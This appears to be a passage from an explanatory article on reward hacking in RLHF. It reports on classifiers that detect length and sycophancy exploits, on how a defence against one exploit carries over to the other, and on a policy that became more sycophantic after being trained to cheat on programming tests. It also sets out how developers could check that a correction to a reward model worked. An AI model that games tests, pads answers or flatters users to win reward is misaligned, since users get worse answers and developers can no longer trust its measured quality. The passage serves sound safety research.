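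A classifier trained on length exploits could also detect sycophantic ones, and vice versa. In these transfer tests, the classifiers rated a genuine answer above an exploit 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% when one of the two exploit types was cheating on programming tests. This suggests that the reward model represents length and sycophancy exploits similarly.

The defense also transferred from one shortcut to the other. The policy's sycophancy rate was 72.4% under ordinary RLHF and 42.1% with the classifier trained only on length exploits. The classifier trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens. Suppressing one shortcut therefore does not always move the policy to the other.

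The classifier may have helped because it detects something the exploits have in common, whereas a length penalty only counts tokens. A policy can avoid that penalty by writing a short answer that still exploits the reward model. A shared representation is also a risk, because learning one exploit can encourage others. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to cheat on programming tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although they didn't reward sycophancy.

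These results don't rule out that the policy switched to some other feature. Beigi and colleagues checked helpfulness and win rates as well as the exploits, but didn't track confidence. Their results also seem to conflict with the Reddit analysis, in which endorsing answers were shorter, whereas the length exploit in the classifier experiment was verbosity. But the two studies measured different behavior.

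### What would show that a correction worked

Correcting one feature at a time is still reasonable, because an uncorrected reward model keeps a known bias and a large improvement may justify a small side effect. For example, Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty that prevents agreement from increasing while changing the policy as little as possible. Other features could still change if they are more common in agreeing answers.

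Convincing evidence would come from training policies with and without the correction, starting from at least two unrelated base policies. Developers would then compare the policies' own answers using a quality measure that doesn't share the reward model's biases. They would also track length, confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and perhaps refusals and formatting. Even then, a policy could have moved to a shortcut they didn't measure.

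The quality measure has to cover the abilities the correction might damage. In the length-penalty experiment, measuring only multiple-choice accuracy would have hidden the damage.

If quality falls, developers can repeat the training with a weaker correction. If quality improves at some lower strength, the original correction was too large. If no strength helps, the feature probably carries real information about quality, and developers need to separate its useful part from the shortcut.

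They also need enough training runs to rule out meaningful harm. With the 4-point penalty, the 95% interval for open-ended accuracy ran from 47% to 57%, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss of 9 percentage points.
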